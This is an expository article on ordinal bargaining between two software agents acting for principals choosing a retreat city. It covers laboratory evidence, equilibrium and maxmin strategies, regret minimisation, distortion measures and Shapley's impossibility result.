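In their 2014 article, de Clippel and colleagues explain this as a response to the other side's intentions. With the second pair of rankings, the first party could do little except choose between its own favourite and the other party's, and almost nobody punished it for choosing its own. With the third pair, it had a fair alternative and left it out. The researchers compare this with an earlier experiment in which people could reject an 80/20 split of some money, leaving both sides with nothing. In that experiment, 44 per cent rejected the split when the proposer could have offered an even one, compared with 18 per cent when the proposer had no other option.

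People might react the same way under Barberà and Coelho's three shortlisting rules if the first party leaves an obvious compromise off the shortlist. An agent that knows both rankings can calculate which shortlist is best for itself, but it would also have to consider how a person will feel about that shortlist.

### Simultaneous vetoes and the effect of practice

The 2014 article covers only the 158 students who used veto-rank or shortlisting. Between 26 and 50 per cent of the veto-rank students struck and ranked the options honestly, depending on the pair of rankings. Many of the others chose what would be best against an honest opponent, such as striking the opponent's favourite.

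Practice did not remove the inefficiency that can result when both sides do this. With the second pair of rankings, 6 per cent of deals were inefficient among students who met the pair early and 12 per cent among those who met it late. Where practice had a clear effect, it improved shortlisting. With the fourth pair, the share of deals that gave someone less than the middle choice fell from 16 to 6 per cent.

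Some evidence suggests that professionals also misstate their preferences in veto-rank. In a 2011 version of the paper, de Clippel and colleagues looked for New Jersey employers that had considered the same two arbitrators in two separate disputes and had not worked with either in between. In 84 of the 249 cases they found, the employer reversed the order of the two names. Reversals were more common when more time had passed between the disputes, so some employers had probably changed their minds. But even when both disputes took place in the same year, 9 of 53 employers reversed the order, which is harder to explain by a change in preferences.

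Hazon and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment, conducted mostly with non-students, that compared shortlisting with two kinds of simultaneous veto for two people choosing among five options. In one kind, both parties cast all their vetoes at once. In the other, they cast one veto each, saw the result and then cast the next. Vetoing all at once was less efficient than shortlisting and led to very unequal results. Vetoing in stages was as efficient as shortlisting and gave neither party a first-mover advantage, whereas in shortlisting the party that went first gained more as people became experienced. Letting people see each other's vetoes as they go seems to prevent much of the inefficiency, even without strict turn-taking.

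### How far the results apply

The participants in the retreat experiment were mostly young and came from computer science programmes at the researchers' own universities. Hazon and colleagues plan to repeat the study with people from other backgrounds and cultures. The trip was also hypothetical, and participants might have bargained harder over a real one.

The New York students negotiated for real money, but they knew more than a ranking. Each step down a party's list cost that party 25 cents, so the students could compare how much one side gained with how much the other lost. Their sense of a fair compromise may have depended on those amounts. If the second choice had been worth 5 cents instead of 75, they might not have seen b as a fair result with the third pair of rankings.

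The participants in these laboratory tests knew both rankings. This made a good compromise easy to spot, and it let the agent in the retreat experiment choose its proposals and predict what would follow a refusal. Hazon and colleagues did not test the no-information case, partly because their strategy for it allows several proposals at each turn, so they would have needed another rule for choosing among them.

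## Playing when the other side's ranking is unknown

Suppose now that each agent sees only its own principal's ranking. A's agent then cannot use the equilibrium strategies, because their first step is to find the cities that both sides rank low. The agent needs a plan that depends only on A's ranking and the length of the list.

### Ex-post equilibrium

Ideally, A's agent would have no reason to change its plan after learning B's ranking. An ex-post equilibrium meets this condition for both agents. A strategy specifies how an agent plays for each ranking its principal might have. Two strategies form an ex-post equilibrium if, for every pair of rankings, neither party could have got a better deal by playing differently against the other's strategy. In a subgame-perfect ex-post equilibrium, this also holds from every point in the negotiation onwards.

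According to *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020), Holmström and Myerson introduced the idea in 1983 as uniform incentive compatibility, and Crémer and McLean first applied it to auctions in 1985. It is attractive because it doesn't depend on players' beliefs about each other's preferences. In the usual equilibrium for games with private information, each player's best strategy depends on the probabilities it assigns to those preferences, so changing the probabilities can change the result.

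With two cities, an ex-post equilibrium is easy to find. The responding agent gets its principal's preferred city regardless of the first proposal, so neither agent would change its strategy after seeing the other side's ranking.

Hazon and colleagues use an example with six outcomes to show that, in general, no subgame-perfect version exists for the procedure. Party p1 goes first. The table gives p1's true ranking, a ranking it might pretend to have, and the ranking of the other party, p2.

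| Place | p1's true ranking | p1's feigned ranking | p2's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o6 | o6 | o4 |
| 2 | o3 | o3 | o5 |
| 3 | o4 | o2 | o3 |
| 4 | o5 | o1 | o6 |
| 5 | o2 | o5 | o2 |
| 6 | o1 | o4 | o1 |

With six outcomes, p1 has two refusals and p2 has three. Suppose first that both parties know p1's true ranking. Both want to block o1 and o2, so in equilibrium each party first proposes one of them and the other refuses it. Of the four remaining outcomes, p1 can block o5 and p2 can block o3 and o6, so the deal is o4.

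If p1 really had the feigned ranking, it would use its two refusals to block o4 and o5, which are p2's two favourites. p2 would block o1, o2 and o6. That leaves only o3, which p1 truly prefers to o4.

Now suppose an ex-post subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. It must also be a subgame-perfect equilibrium for each pair of rankings, so it must lead to o4 when p1 has the true ranking and to o3 when p1 has the feigned one. Because p2 can't see p1's ranking, its strategy is the same in both cases. When p1 has the true ranking, it can therefore get o3 by playing as if it had the feigned one. It prefers o3 to o4, so the supposed equilibrium cannot exist.

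The 2018 version of the paper by Hazon and colleagues used the same proof to make the broader claim that the procedure has no ex-post equilibrium of any kind. The proof doesn't establish this, because it relies on each pair of rankings having only one equilibrium result, which is true of subgame-perfect equilibria but not of Nash equilibria in general. In the retreat example, B's agent could threaten to refuse Paris, Los Angeles and London whenever A's agent proposes them. Against that threat, A's agent can do no better than propose Tokyo, so Tokyo is a Nash equilibrium result even though the subgame-perfect result is Paris. The 2024 version makes only the narrower claim.

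The broader claim is still true for lists of three or more outcomes, at least if the agents don't randomise, but it needs a different argument:

1. In an ex-post equilibrium, neither party can gain by playing as if it had another ranking. The two strategies therefore amount to a rule that turns two rankings into a deal and that neither party can manipulate by misreporting its own.
2. Each party can secure an outcome from its guaranteed set. If the rankings are exact opposites, the two guaranteed sets have only one outcome in common, so the rule must select it. Any outcome on the list could be in that position, so the rule can produce every outcome.
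3. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting from the 1970s, says that a rule with at least three possible results can be safe from manipulation only if it always gives one particular party its favourite.
4. When the rankings are exact opposites, neither party gets its favourite. The rule therefore can't exist.

Hazon and colleagues point out that their result also rules out a solution in dominant strategies, where each party's strategy is best no matter what the other does.

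### The maxmin strategy

Since no plan is best against every ranking, an agent can instead look for the plan with the best worst case. This is the maxmin strategy, and Hazon and colleagues show that it takes a simple form:

- When proposing, choose any outcome in the guaranteed set.
- When responding, accept the proposal if it is in the guaranteed set, and refuse it otherwise.

The agent recalculates its guaranteed set each round from the remaining outcomes and refusals. This secures one of A's top four cities, because A's agent keeps a refusal for each of the other three. When B's agent refuses a proposal, A's guaranteed set loses that city but does not gain a worse one.

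No other strategy can guarantee A a better outcome. If B's ranking is the reverse of A's, B's agent can use its three refusals to block Paris, Los Angeles and London, which leaves A with Tokyo at best. The same holds for a list of any length. A party's guaranteed set always has one more outcome than the counterparty has refusals, so a hostile counterparty can block all of the set except its lowest-ranked outcome. Hazon and colleagues reach the same conclusion by induction on the number of outcomes.

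Their induction also shows what an agent loses by deviating. Suppose B's agent goes first and proposes London, and A's agent refuses, hoping for Paris. Six cities remain, and A's agent needs its two remaining refusals for Buenos Aires and Rome, so it can no longer be sure of avoiding New York. Refusing an acceptable proposal always lowers the guarantee by one place among the remaining outcomes, whether the proposal is Los Angeles or Tokyo, though refusing Tokyo gives up less.

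The strategy's weakness is that it treats all acceptable outcomes alike. If B's agent opens with Tokyo, A's agent accepts at once, even though A ranks three of the remaining cities higher and B might have agreed to any of them.

### Robust-optimization equilibrium

The maxmin strategy guards against a counterparty that may be hostile or irrational. In 2006, Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas proposed a less pessimistic idea, the robust-optimization equilibrium, which Hazon and colleagues adapt to rankings. Each party assumes the other will follow its strategy sensibly, but prepares for the worst ranking the other might have. Two strategies form an equilibrium if neither party can improve its worst case by changing its own strategy.

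Any two maxmin strategies pass this test. When both agents use one, the deal lies in both guaranteed sets. From A's point of view, the worst ranking B could have is the reverse of A's own, because Tokyo is then the only city in both sets. If A's agent changed its strategy in that case, B's agent would still refuse Paris, Los Angeles and London, because it would be following its maxmin strategy and ranks those three last. A couldn't get anything better than Tokyo, so its worst case wouldn't improve. The same reasoning applies to B.

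This is a weak form of stability because the test covers only the worst case. In the retreat example, A's agent may open with Los Angeles, its principal's second choice. Los Angeles is B's fourth choice, so B's agent accepts. Both colleagues would have preferred Paris, but both agents have still followed a robust-optimization equilibrium. A's agent could open with any of the four cities that both sides like, and B's agent would accept it. Even if B had the same ranking as A, the agents could settle on Tokyo, the fourth choice of both.

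The concept does determine the deal when the two refusable sets share no outcomes. Only one outcome is then jointly acceptable, and two maxmin strategies must lead to it. The parties would reach the same deal if each knew the other's ranking.

### The best-first rule

An agent can avoid outcomes like Los Angeles by choosing its proposals more carefully. Hazon and colleagues suggest that it respond as in any maxmin strategy but always propose the best outcome in its guaranteed set, which is its principal's favourite among the remaining outcomes. They reason that the counterparty's guaranteed set is at least as large as its refusable set, so a counterparty whose ranking is unknown is at least as likely to accept a proposal as to refuse it. With seven cities, B's agent would accept Paris under four sevenths of B's possible rankings.

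They offer the rule as a heuristic, but when both sides use it, the deal is always efficient.

- If that outcome was still available when the agents agreed, the party that proposed the deal likes it less than the deal. Otherwise that party would have proposed it instead.
- If it was no longer available, one party had refused it. That party refuses only outcomes in its refusable set, and the final deal comes from its guaranteed set, so it too likes the refused outcome less than the deal.

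Any other outcome would leave at least one party worse off, because an outcome that both preferred would already have been proposed and accepted. This also holds when the negotiation runs to the last round and the parties have refused every other outcome. Neither agent needs to know anything about the other's ranking, but both must follow the rule.

In the retreat example, if A's agent goes first, it opens with Paris, and B's agent accepts because Paris is B's third choice. If B's agent goes first, it opens with Tokyo, A's fourth choice, and A's agent accepts. When both agents know both rankings, the deal is still Paris if A's agent starts, but it is London if B's agent starts. Lack of information therefore changes the deal only when B's agent starts, giving B an outcome one place higher in its ranking and A an outcome one place lower.

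The rule isn't always the best way to play, even for an agent that wants to keep its guarantee. Suppose B ranks the cities Tokyo, London, Los Angeles, Buenos Aires, Paris, Rome, New York. If A's agent opens with Paris, B's agent refuses and proposes Tokyo, which A's agent accepts. Opening with Los Angeles would have got A its second choice instead of its fourth, but A's agent had no way of knowing this.

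Two best-first agents also do not form an ex-post equilibrium. When B's agent opens with Tokyo in the original example, A's agent could refuse, as if A ranked Tokyo fifth or lower, and then propose Paris, which B's agent would accept. Feigning a different ranking would get A an outcome three places higher in its true ranking, but A's agent would have to give up part of its guarantee without knowing whether the attempt would succeed.

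### When only one side is informed

A cautious agent is easy to exploit if the other side knows its principal's ranking. The 2018 version of the paper by Hazon and colleagues shows how. If B's agent knows A's ranking and knows that A's agent will play a maxmin strategy, it looks for B's favorite among A's top four cities, which is Tokyo.

If B's agent goes first, it proposes Tokyo, and A's agent accepts. If A's agent goes first and proposes Paris, B's agent refuses and then proposes Tokyo. A's agent accepts because it is saving its three remaining refusals for New York, Buenos Aires and Rome. Either way, A gets its fourth choice, which is the worst result that its guarantee allows against any strategy B's agent might use.

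The next table compares the deals in the retreat example. Each agent that doesn't know the other side's ranking uses the best-first rule.

| Who knows the other side's ranking | Deal if A goes first | Deal if B goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Paris | London |
| Neither | Paris | Tokyo |
| Only A | Paris | Paris |
| Only B | Tokyo | Tokyo |

When only one party knows the other's ranking, it no longer matters who goes first. The informed party gets its favourite city from the other party's guaranteed set either way.

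The example covers only one pair of rankings. If we fix A's ranking and average over all 5,040 rankings that B might have, the outcome's average place in each party's ranking is as follows, where 1 is the party's favourite.

| Who knows the other side's ranking | First proposer | Other party |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.85 | 2.11 |
| Neither | 1.76 | 2.26 |
| Only the first proposer | 1.60 | 2.50 |
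| Only the other party | 2.50 | 1.60 |

On this measure, two uninformed agents that both use the best-first rule do almost as well as two informed ones. Their two averages add up to 4.03 places without information and 3.96 with it. Small differences between these averages mean little, because the averages treat all steps down a ranking as equal and all rankings as equally likely. The larger danger for an uninformed party is that the other side knows more.

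The informed party also takes a risk. When B's agent refuses Paris to propose Tokyo, it uses up a refusal on a city that B finds acceptable. If A's agent is not cautious and refuses Tokyo, B can then be sure only of Buenos Aires or better, instead of Los Angeles or better. False information can also hurt B. If B's agent wrongly believes that A ranks New York fourth and Tokyo fifth, it will propose London instead of Tokyo, and A will get a city one place higher in its ranking.

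In more complex negotiations, an agent that knows the other side's priorities may fail to use them to its advantage. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language-model agents bargain over a car purchase with ten terms, including price, colour and delivery date. In some conditions, one or both agents received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. Over 100 trials per condition, giving the summary only to the seller raised the buyer's average utility and lowered the seller's. The informed agents often identified the other side's priorities early and correctly in their written reasoning, but they tended to concede what the other side wanted without getting enough in return.

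The main model in that experiment was Qwen3-235B-A22B, released in 2025, and newer models may bargain better. The task was also much harder than exploiting a maxmin strategy in no-repeat alternating offers, which only requires the informed agent to find one outcome and propose it. A few lines of ordinary code can do that.

### Learning from proposals and refusals

An agent that begins with no information about the other side's ranking may learn something about it during the talks. If B's agent follows the best-first rule and opens with Tokyo, Tokyo must be B's favourite, and only 720 of the 5,040 possible rankings remain. If A's agent goes first and proposes Paris, and B's agent refuses and then proposes Tokyo, only 360 remain.

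Most research on learning from offers studies procedures that let the parties make many offers and return to earlier ones. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a list of hypotheses about which options the other side likes and how much each issue matters to it. After each offer, the agent updates the probability of each hypothesis using Bayes' rule, and a language model helps it use what the other side writes. The method assumes that the other side concedes gradually. The number of hypotheses grows factorially with the number of issues, but approximations can keep the calculation manageable.

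The negotiating agent in *ChargingBoul* (2025) uses a simpler frequency-based model, which it updates with every bid it receives. Such models typically treat an option as important to the other side if it keeps appearing in that side's bids.

The ban on repeats removes much of this evidence. With seven cities, B's agent can propose at most four, each only once, so A's agent learns nothing by counting how often B's agent proposes each city. A refusal also gives information about a city that has just left the list, which helps only if it bears on the remaining options. Such information is more useful when the outcomes are packages of city, month and hotel. If B's agent keeps proposing different packages in Tokyo, or refuses Paris in both May and June, A's agent can reasonably draw conclusions about the remaining Tokyo and Paris packages.

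All of these inferences depend on an assumption about how B's agent plays. An informed agent would refuse Paris, B's third choice, to get Tokyo, and an observer who took the refusal at face value would wrongly place Paris in B's bottom three. Likewise, an agent that follows the full-information equilibrium strategy proposes cities that nobody wants, so A's agent would be badly wrong to take such a proposal for B's favourite.

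A's agent can safely use its inferences to choose which acceptable outcome to propose next, because A's guarantee stays the same if B's agent refuses. Refusing an acceptable outcome based on a guess is riskier. Suppose B's agent opens with Tokyo, and A's agent assumes that B's agent uses the best-first rule and that every ranking B could have of the other six cities is equally likely. If A's agent refuses Tokyo and then follows the best-first rule itself, the chances are as follows.

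| Deal after refusing Tokyo | Chance |
|---|---|
| Paris | 50% |
| Los Angeles | 20% |
| London | 15% |
| New York | 15% |

Refusing gives A an 85 per cent chance of a better city and a 15 per cent chance of a worse one. Many people would take that gamble, but the percentages come from a prior that the agent has no evidence for, and A's ranking doesn't measure how much worse New York is than Tokyo.

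### Minimising regret

Minimax regret lets an agent make such a choice without probabilities. An agent's regret is the difference between what it got and the best it could have got with full knowledge of the other side. The agent chooses the strategy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, apply this idea to games in which each player knows only a set of possible preferences, or types, for the others. If A's agent plays strategy s against B's strategy, and B has type t, its regret is

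R(s, t) = max over s′ of u(s′, t) − u(s, t),

where u is A's utility and s′ stands for any strategy that A's agent could have used. In a minimax-regret equilibrium, each player's strategy minimises the largest value of R over all the types that the other player might have. An ex-post equilibrium is the special case in which that value is zero for both players. Ex-post equilibria may not exist, but Hyafil and Boutilier prove that every finite game of this kind has a minimax-regret equilibrium if the players are allowed to randomise.

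The formula subtracts utilities, so they must be cardinal. In the earlier case where B's agent opens with Tokyo, suppose A's agent considers only two plans, accepting Tokyo, or refusing it and then using the best-first rule. If it accepts, its largest regret is the utility gap between Paris and Tokyo, because refusing might have led to Paris. If it refuses, its largest regret is the gap between Tokyo and New York. The table gives two sets of invented utilities that both fit A's ranking.

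| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 10 | 10 |
| Tokyo | 7 | 4 |
| New York | 1 | 3 |
| Largest regret from accepting Tokyo | 3 | 6 |
| Largest regret from refusing Tokyo | 6 | 1 |
| Choice that minimises regret | accept | refuse |

An agent with only a ranking can't tell which column applies. It could measure regret by counting places on the list, but that would assume each city is better than the next by the same amount. The maxmin strategy avoids the problem because finding the worst of several results requires only their order. The existence theorem also depends on randomised strategies, which an agent can't compare without knowing how its principal values gambles.

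Researchers disagree about what an agent should be uncertain about. Hyafil and Boutilier take the other player's strategy as given and consider every type it might have, much as the robust-optimization equilibrium does. In *Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008), players minimise regret over the strategies that others might use, then repeat the process with the strategies that remain. An agent using this method doesn't need to know how the other side will play, but it still needs utilities.

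Regret fits more naturally when the parties bargain over money. *Minimax-regret strategies for bargaining over several variables* (1989) studies sealed-bid bargaining over price and quantity, and defines regret as the extra profit a player could have made with hindsight. Suppose a buyer and a seller each write down a price, and trade halfway between the two if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. A buyer who values the item at $90, and knows only that the seller might ask for $0 or more, should bid $60 to minimize the largest possible regret. If the seller asks for $0, the buyer pays $30 but could have paid nothing by bidding $0. If the seller asks for slightly more than $60, the buyer misses a profit of almost $30. A higher bid would increase the first regret, and a lower bid would increase the second.

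Linhart (2001), in *Bargaining solutions with non-standard objectives*, found that minimising regret leads to a unique solution, whereas maximising expected profit does not. Peters and Bossert, in *Minimax Regret and Efficient Bargaining Under Uncertainty*, consider bargainers who must agree before they know which of several bargaining problems they face. For two bargainers who minimise regret, they describe a class of efficient solutions. The theory is less helpful for three or more, because only dictatorial solutions are then efficient.

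### Guarantees that involve chance

The maxmin strategy gives the best guarantee within no-repeat alternating offers, but another procedure might offer a better one. In *Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining*, Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin (2021) look for the best guarantees possible under any procedure that treats all parties alike and all outcomes alike. As with the maxmin strategy, a party needs only its own ranking to secure these guarantees.

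Without lotteries, two parties can do no better than to have equal numbers of vetoes, as many as the list allows. With seven cities, each party gets three vetoes, and no-repeat alternating offers provides exactly that. With six cities, each should get two, but no-repeat alternating offers gives one party a third. If a coin toss decides who moves first, each party has an even chance of being guaranteed its third choice or better, and is otherwise guaranteed its fourth or better.

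Bogomolnaia and colleagues consider lotteries more general than that coin toss. They show that with two parties, the guarantees that can't be improved are exactly those that are symmetrical around the middle of the ranking, with first place as likely as last, second as likely as second to last, and so on. Several guarantees meet this condition for seven cities.

| Procedure | What each party is sure of, at worst |
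|---|---|
| Three vetoes each | its fourth choice |
| One veto each, then a randomly chosen party decides | an even chance of its second or sixth choice |
| A randomly chosen party decides | an even chance of its first or last choice |
| A random draw among all seven | an equal chance of every place |

None of these is best for every principal. Bogomolnaia and colleagues think vetoes suit decisions such as choosing an expensive infrastructure project or filling a post for life, while letting a randomly chosen party decide makes sense for dividing time between activities. If A and B hold a retreat every year, they might be content to take turns choosing. For a single retreat, A's agent can't tell from the ranking whether A would give up a guarantee of Tokyo for an even chance of Paris or Rome.

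## Judging a deal when strength of preference is unknown

Paris, London and Tokyo are all efficient deals for the retreat, but the rankings do not show which of them is worth most to the two colleagues together. The table gives two cases consistent with the rankings. In both, having no retreat is worth 0, and each colleague's favourite city is worth 100. New York, Buenos Aires and Rome are worth less to each colleague than any of the four cities shown.

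| City | A, case 1 | B, case 1 | Total | A, case 2 | B, case 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 100 | 10 | 110 | 100 | 55 | 155 |
| Los Angeles | 99 | 9 | 108 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| London | 98 | 95 | 193 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Tokyo | 5 | 100 | 105 | 5 | 100 | 105 |

In case 1, A would be almost as happy in London as in Paris, while B would get little from Paris. In case 2, A cares about little besides Paris, and B likes Paris nearly as much as London. London has the highest total in case 1, and Paris has the highest in case 2. Nash's product rule picks the same cities, with 9,310 for London against 1,000 for Paris in case 1, and 5,500 for Paris against 600 for London in case 2.

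An agent that sees only rankings cannot tell these cases apart. If A's agent goes first, the equilibrium deal is Paris, which in case 1 is worth only 57 per cent of the best total. If B's agent goes first, the deal is London, which in case 2 is worth 45 per cent of the best total.

### Distortion

Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced a measure of this loss in 2006, called distortion. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, survey the research that followed. For a deal x, the distortion is the largest possible value of

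(highest total value of any deal) ÷ (total value of x),

over all the utilities that fit the rankings. The distortion of a rule is its worst result over all rankings. In case 1, the ratio for Paris is 193/110, or about 1.75, but other utilities could make it larger.

Without a limit on the utilities, the ratio can be arbitrarily large. *A Few Queries Go a Long Way* (2020) gives the example of two people who want the same item most. Only one can have it, and the other might value it a million times more. Researchers therefore usually assume that each person's utilities are at least 0 and add up to 1 across the list. An alternative is to set each person's utility to 1 for their best outcome and 0 for their worst.

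*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) proves that when utilities add up to 1, in the worst case each person values some number of their top choices equally and everything else at zero. For the seven cities, that leaves 49 combinations to check.

If the deal is Paris, the worst case is that A likes all seven cities equally, at 1/7 each, and B cares only about Tokyo. Tokyo is then worth 8/7 in total and Paris 1/7, so the distortion is 8. Tokyo also has a distortion of 8, with the roles reversed. London's distortion has no upper limit, because London is worth nothing to either agent if A cares only about Paris and B only about Tokyo.

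By the same reasoning, when two parties have different favourites, a deal that is neither's favourite has unlimited distortion, and the better of the two favourites has a distortion of exactly m + 1 on a list of m outcomes. A designer minimising distortion without using chance would therefore always give one party its first choice, even if the other ranked it last. That would remove the guarantee that no-repeat alternating offers provides. When the rankings are exact opposites, that procedure leads to the middle outcome, which has unlimited distortion.

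This is as much a reason to doubt the measure as the procedure. Few people who rank London second out of seven think it worthless, and the worst case requires both colleagues to feel that strongly about a single city. The distortion also depends on the scale. If each colleague's best city is worth 1 and the worst 0, the distortion of Paris falls from 8 to 2, though London's is still unlimited.

### What chance and distance change

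A coin toss between the two parties' favourite cities does much better. A has an even chance of getting A's favourite, so as long as no city is worth less than zero, A's expected value is at least half of what any city would give A. The same is true of B. The expected total is therefore at least half the highest possible total, so the distortion is at most 2, whatever scale the utilities are on. Each party's expected gain is also at least half of the most it could get, so the product of the expected gains is at least a quarter of the maximum product.

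The best lottery for the retreat is only slightly better. When utilities add up to 1, the linear program of Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues gives Paris and Tokyo a 7/15 chance each and London 1/15. This lottery has a distortion of 15/8, so it guarantees 53 per cent of the highest possible total utility instead of 50.

Most research on distortion concerns elections, where the losses can be greater because the voters' first choices may be widely scattered. With n voters and m candidates, the candidate with the most first places is the favourite of at least n/m voters, each of whom values that candidate at 1/m or more. That candidate's total value is therefore at least n/m², while the best possible total is n, so the distortion is at most m². Anshelevich and colleagues explain that no rule without a lottery can achieve slower growth than m². In 2015, Boutilier and colleagues proved that even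 with lotteries the distortion must grow at least with the square root of m. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) found the first rule that matches this limit, in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*.

Growth rates are not very informative for short lists, so Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues computed distortion for two to five outcomes. They studied scoring rules, which give each outcome points for its place in each ranking. The outcome with the most points wins or, if the rule uses a lottery, each outcome's chance of winning is proportional to its points. The table shows the distortion of the best rules they found, next to the m + 1 for two parties.

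| Outcomes | Two parties, no lottery | Any number of people, no lottery | Any number of people, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.50 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 5 | 8.33 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 6 | 11.42 | 2.47 |

Compromises fare much better under a different assumption about utilities. In metric distortion, people and outcomes are points in a space, and a person's disutility from an outcome is the distance between them. Suppose the agents agree on London although Paris has the lower total distance. B prefers London, so B is at least as close to London as to Paris. A's distance to London is at most the length of the route from A to Paris, then to B, then to London, which is at most A's distance to Paris plus twice B's. Adding B's distance to London shows that London's total distance is at most three times that of Paris.

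The argument works for every efficient deal because, for any alternative, at least one party prefers the deal. Equilibrium play and a pair of best-first agents both lead to efficient deals, so metric distortion is at most 3 in both cases. No rule without a lottery can guarantee less, even with two outcomes. For two parties, a coin toss between their favourites lowers the bound to 2, and *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (2026) notes that an example with two voters and two candidates rules out anything lower. The best bound for larger electorates is still unknown, but recent work has narrowed it to between 2.1126 and 2.1248.

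These reassuring numbers hold only if the common space captures everything the colleagues care about and a given distance is equally unpleasant for both. These assumptions might be reasonable when choosing a site for an office that both must travel to. They are harder to defend for a retreat, where A may care more than B about the whole trip.

### Shapley's impossibility result

Distortion measures how much a rule may lose by using only rankings. Lloyd Shapley had earlier raised the more basic problem that a bargaining solution based on rankings alone may not exist. He argued in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967, published in 1969) that a theory of bargaining needs utilities that measure strength of preference.

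*Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments* (Kıbrıs, 2004) states that when two parties bargain over a continuous range of deals, no rule is both ordinally invariant and strongly individually rational. A rule is ordinally invariant if it picks the same physical deal whenever someone rewrites a party's utilities without changing their order. It is strongly individually rational if it always gives both parties more than they would get from no deal.

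Dividing a dollar shows why. Suppose each party's utility equals its share, x for A and y for B, where x + y is at most 1 and both get 0 without a deal. Now change A's utility to x² and B's to 1 − (1 − y)². Each utility still increases with the party's share, so both parties rank the deals as before. The set of possible utility pairs also stays the same. For example, if the parties divide the whole dollar, y is 1 − x, and the new utilities are x² and 1 − x², which still add up to 1.

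Since the two problems have the same set of utility pairs, a rule that uses only that set must choose the same pair in both. Ordinal invariance also requires it to choose the same division of the dollar. An equal split fails because its utilities are 0.5 and 0.5 in the first problem but 0.25 and 0.75 in the second. The only pairs in the set that stay the same are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the rule must choose no deal or give one party the whole dollar.

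The problem arises only with two parties. Kıbrıs notes that for three parties there is an ordinally invariant rule that benefits everyone, and attributes it to Shapley and Martin Shubik.

The argument does not apply to a finite list of outcomes. If a transformation preserves order and maps seven numbers onto the same seven numbers, the highest must stay highest, the second highest must stay second, and so on, so every number stays the same and no contradiction arises. With a finite list, we can also count the outcomes that a party ranks below a given one, and this count stays the same under any order-preserving change of utilities. Kıbrıs and Sertel use this count as a substitute for utility.

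| City | Ranked below it by A | Ranked below it by B | Smaller count | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 6 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| London | 4 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| Tokyo | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |

The rational compromise maximises the smaller count, so it selects both Paris and London. Kıbrıs and Sertel also define count-based versions of the total-value rule and Nash's rule. Both versions select Paris, even in case 1, where London is worth far more.

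Counting outcomes thus makes a solution possible, but it doesn't show how strongly the agents prefer one deal to another. It treats one more city as one more unit of value, so the result depends on how someone drew up the list. Counting also fails when the list is infinite. Kıbrıs and Sertel prove that once infinite lists are allowed, even ones whose outcomes can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, no rule that ignores the outcomes' names can always narrow the choice to a finite number of deals.

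### The case for stopping at rankings

Invented scores can mislead. A designer who gives seven points to each colleague's first choice and one to the last gets a total of 12 for Paris and 11 for London. If case 1 is true, an agent that relies on these totals chooses Paris as the more valuable deal and gives up 83 of the 193 units available. An agent that uses only rankings may also choose Paris, but it doesn't report a total based on invented scores.

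True utilities would not settle the matter either, because adding them requires a common scale. Setting both favourites at 100 assumes that Paris matters as much to A as Tokyo does to B. Suppose the retreat in case 2 matters three times as much to B, so all of B's numbers triple. Tokyo now has the highest total, at 305 against 265 for Paris. Paris still has the highest product, because tripling B's numbers triples every product. Nash's rule therefore needs no common scale, but it doesn't maximise total value.

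Echenique and Núñez note that economists often compare people's gains by assuming that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. They write that such comparisons are conceptually and philosophically difficult without money. The scale they use for the multimatum is a deliberate convention.

Shapley argued for cardinal utilities because bargaining tests how badly people want things, as well as what they want. This is true in a strike or a long contract dispute, where holding out is damaging. In no-repeat alternating offers, refusing a city uses one refusal whether the principal mildly dislikes it or dreads it. The procedure therefore protects a party with weak preferences as fully as one with strong preferences. This is a disadvantage if the aim is to maximize total value, but it also means that neither party gains by pretending to care more.

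### Questions, payments and lotteries

A few questions about strength of preference can recover much of the lost value. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues report that Amanatidis and colleagues proved in 2021 that a rule can keep distortion below a fixed constant by asking each person for a small number of values, which grows only with the square of the logarithm of m.

To choose between Paris and London, it would be enough to ask each colleague how far apart the two cities are on a scale from 0 (no retreat) to 100 (their favourite city). In case 1, A would answer 2 and B would answer 85. In case 2, A would answer 90 and B would answer 5. The gaps are so different that rough answers would do.

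Such questions require honest answers, however. If the larger gap decides the outcome, A and B each have an incentive to claim a gap of 100 in both cases. The questions suit colleagues who trust each other, or a neutral system whose users don't know how it will use their answers. They are much less suitable for agents that serve rival principals.

Side payments make exaggeration more expensive. Suppose the values in the first table are in dollars and the agents have agreed on Paris. In case 1, B would pay up to $85 to switch to London, and A would accept anything above $2. At a price of $40, A ends up with $138 instead of $100, and B with $55 instead of $10. In case 2, B would offer at most $5 and A would want at least $90, so they stay with Paris. If they had started from London in case 2, A could have paid B to switch to Paris.

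Payments can therefore lead to the more valuable deal from either starting point, without a third party measuring anyone's utility. But the colleagues have to bargain over the price, which could be anything from $2 to $85 in case 1. A has a reason to exaggerate how much Paris matters, and if A asks for $90, the switch won't happen. A might even insist on Paris at first just to be paid for giving it up. A wealthy colleague can also outbid one who cares more, and an employer may not want its staff to pay each other over a retreat.

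A lottery needs no money, but rankings do not show whether the colleagues would prefer, for example, a coin toss between Paris and Tokyo to going to London for certain.

| | A, case 1 | B, case 1 | A, case 2 | B, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London for certain | 98 | 95 | 10 | 60 |
| Coin toss between Paris and Tokyo | 52.5 | 55 | 52.5 | 77.5 |

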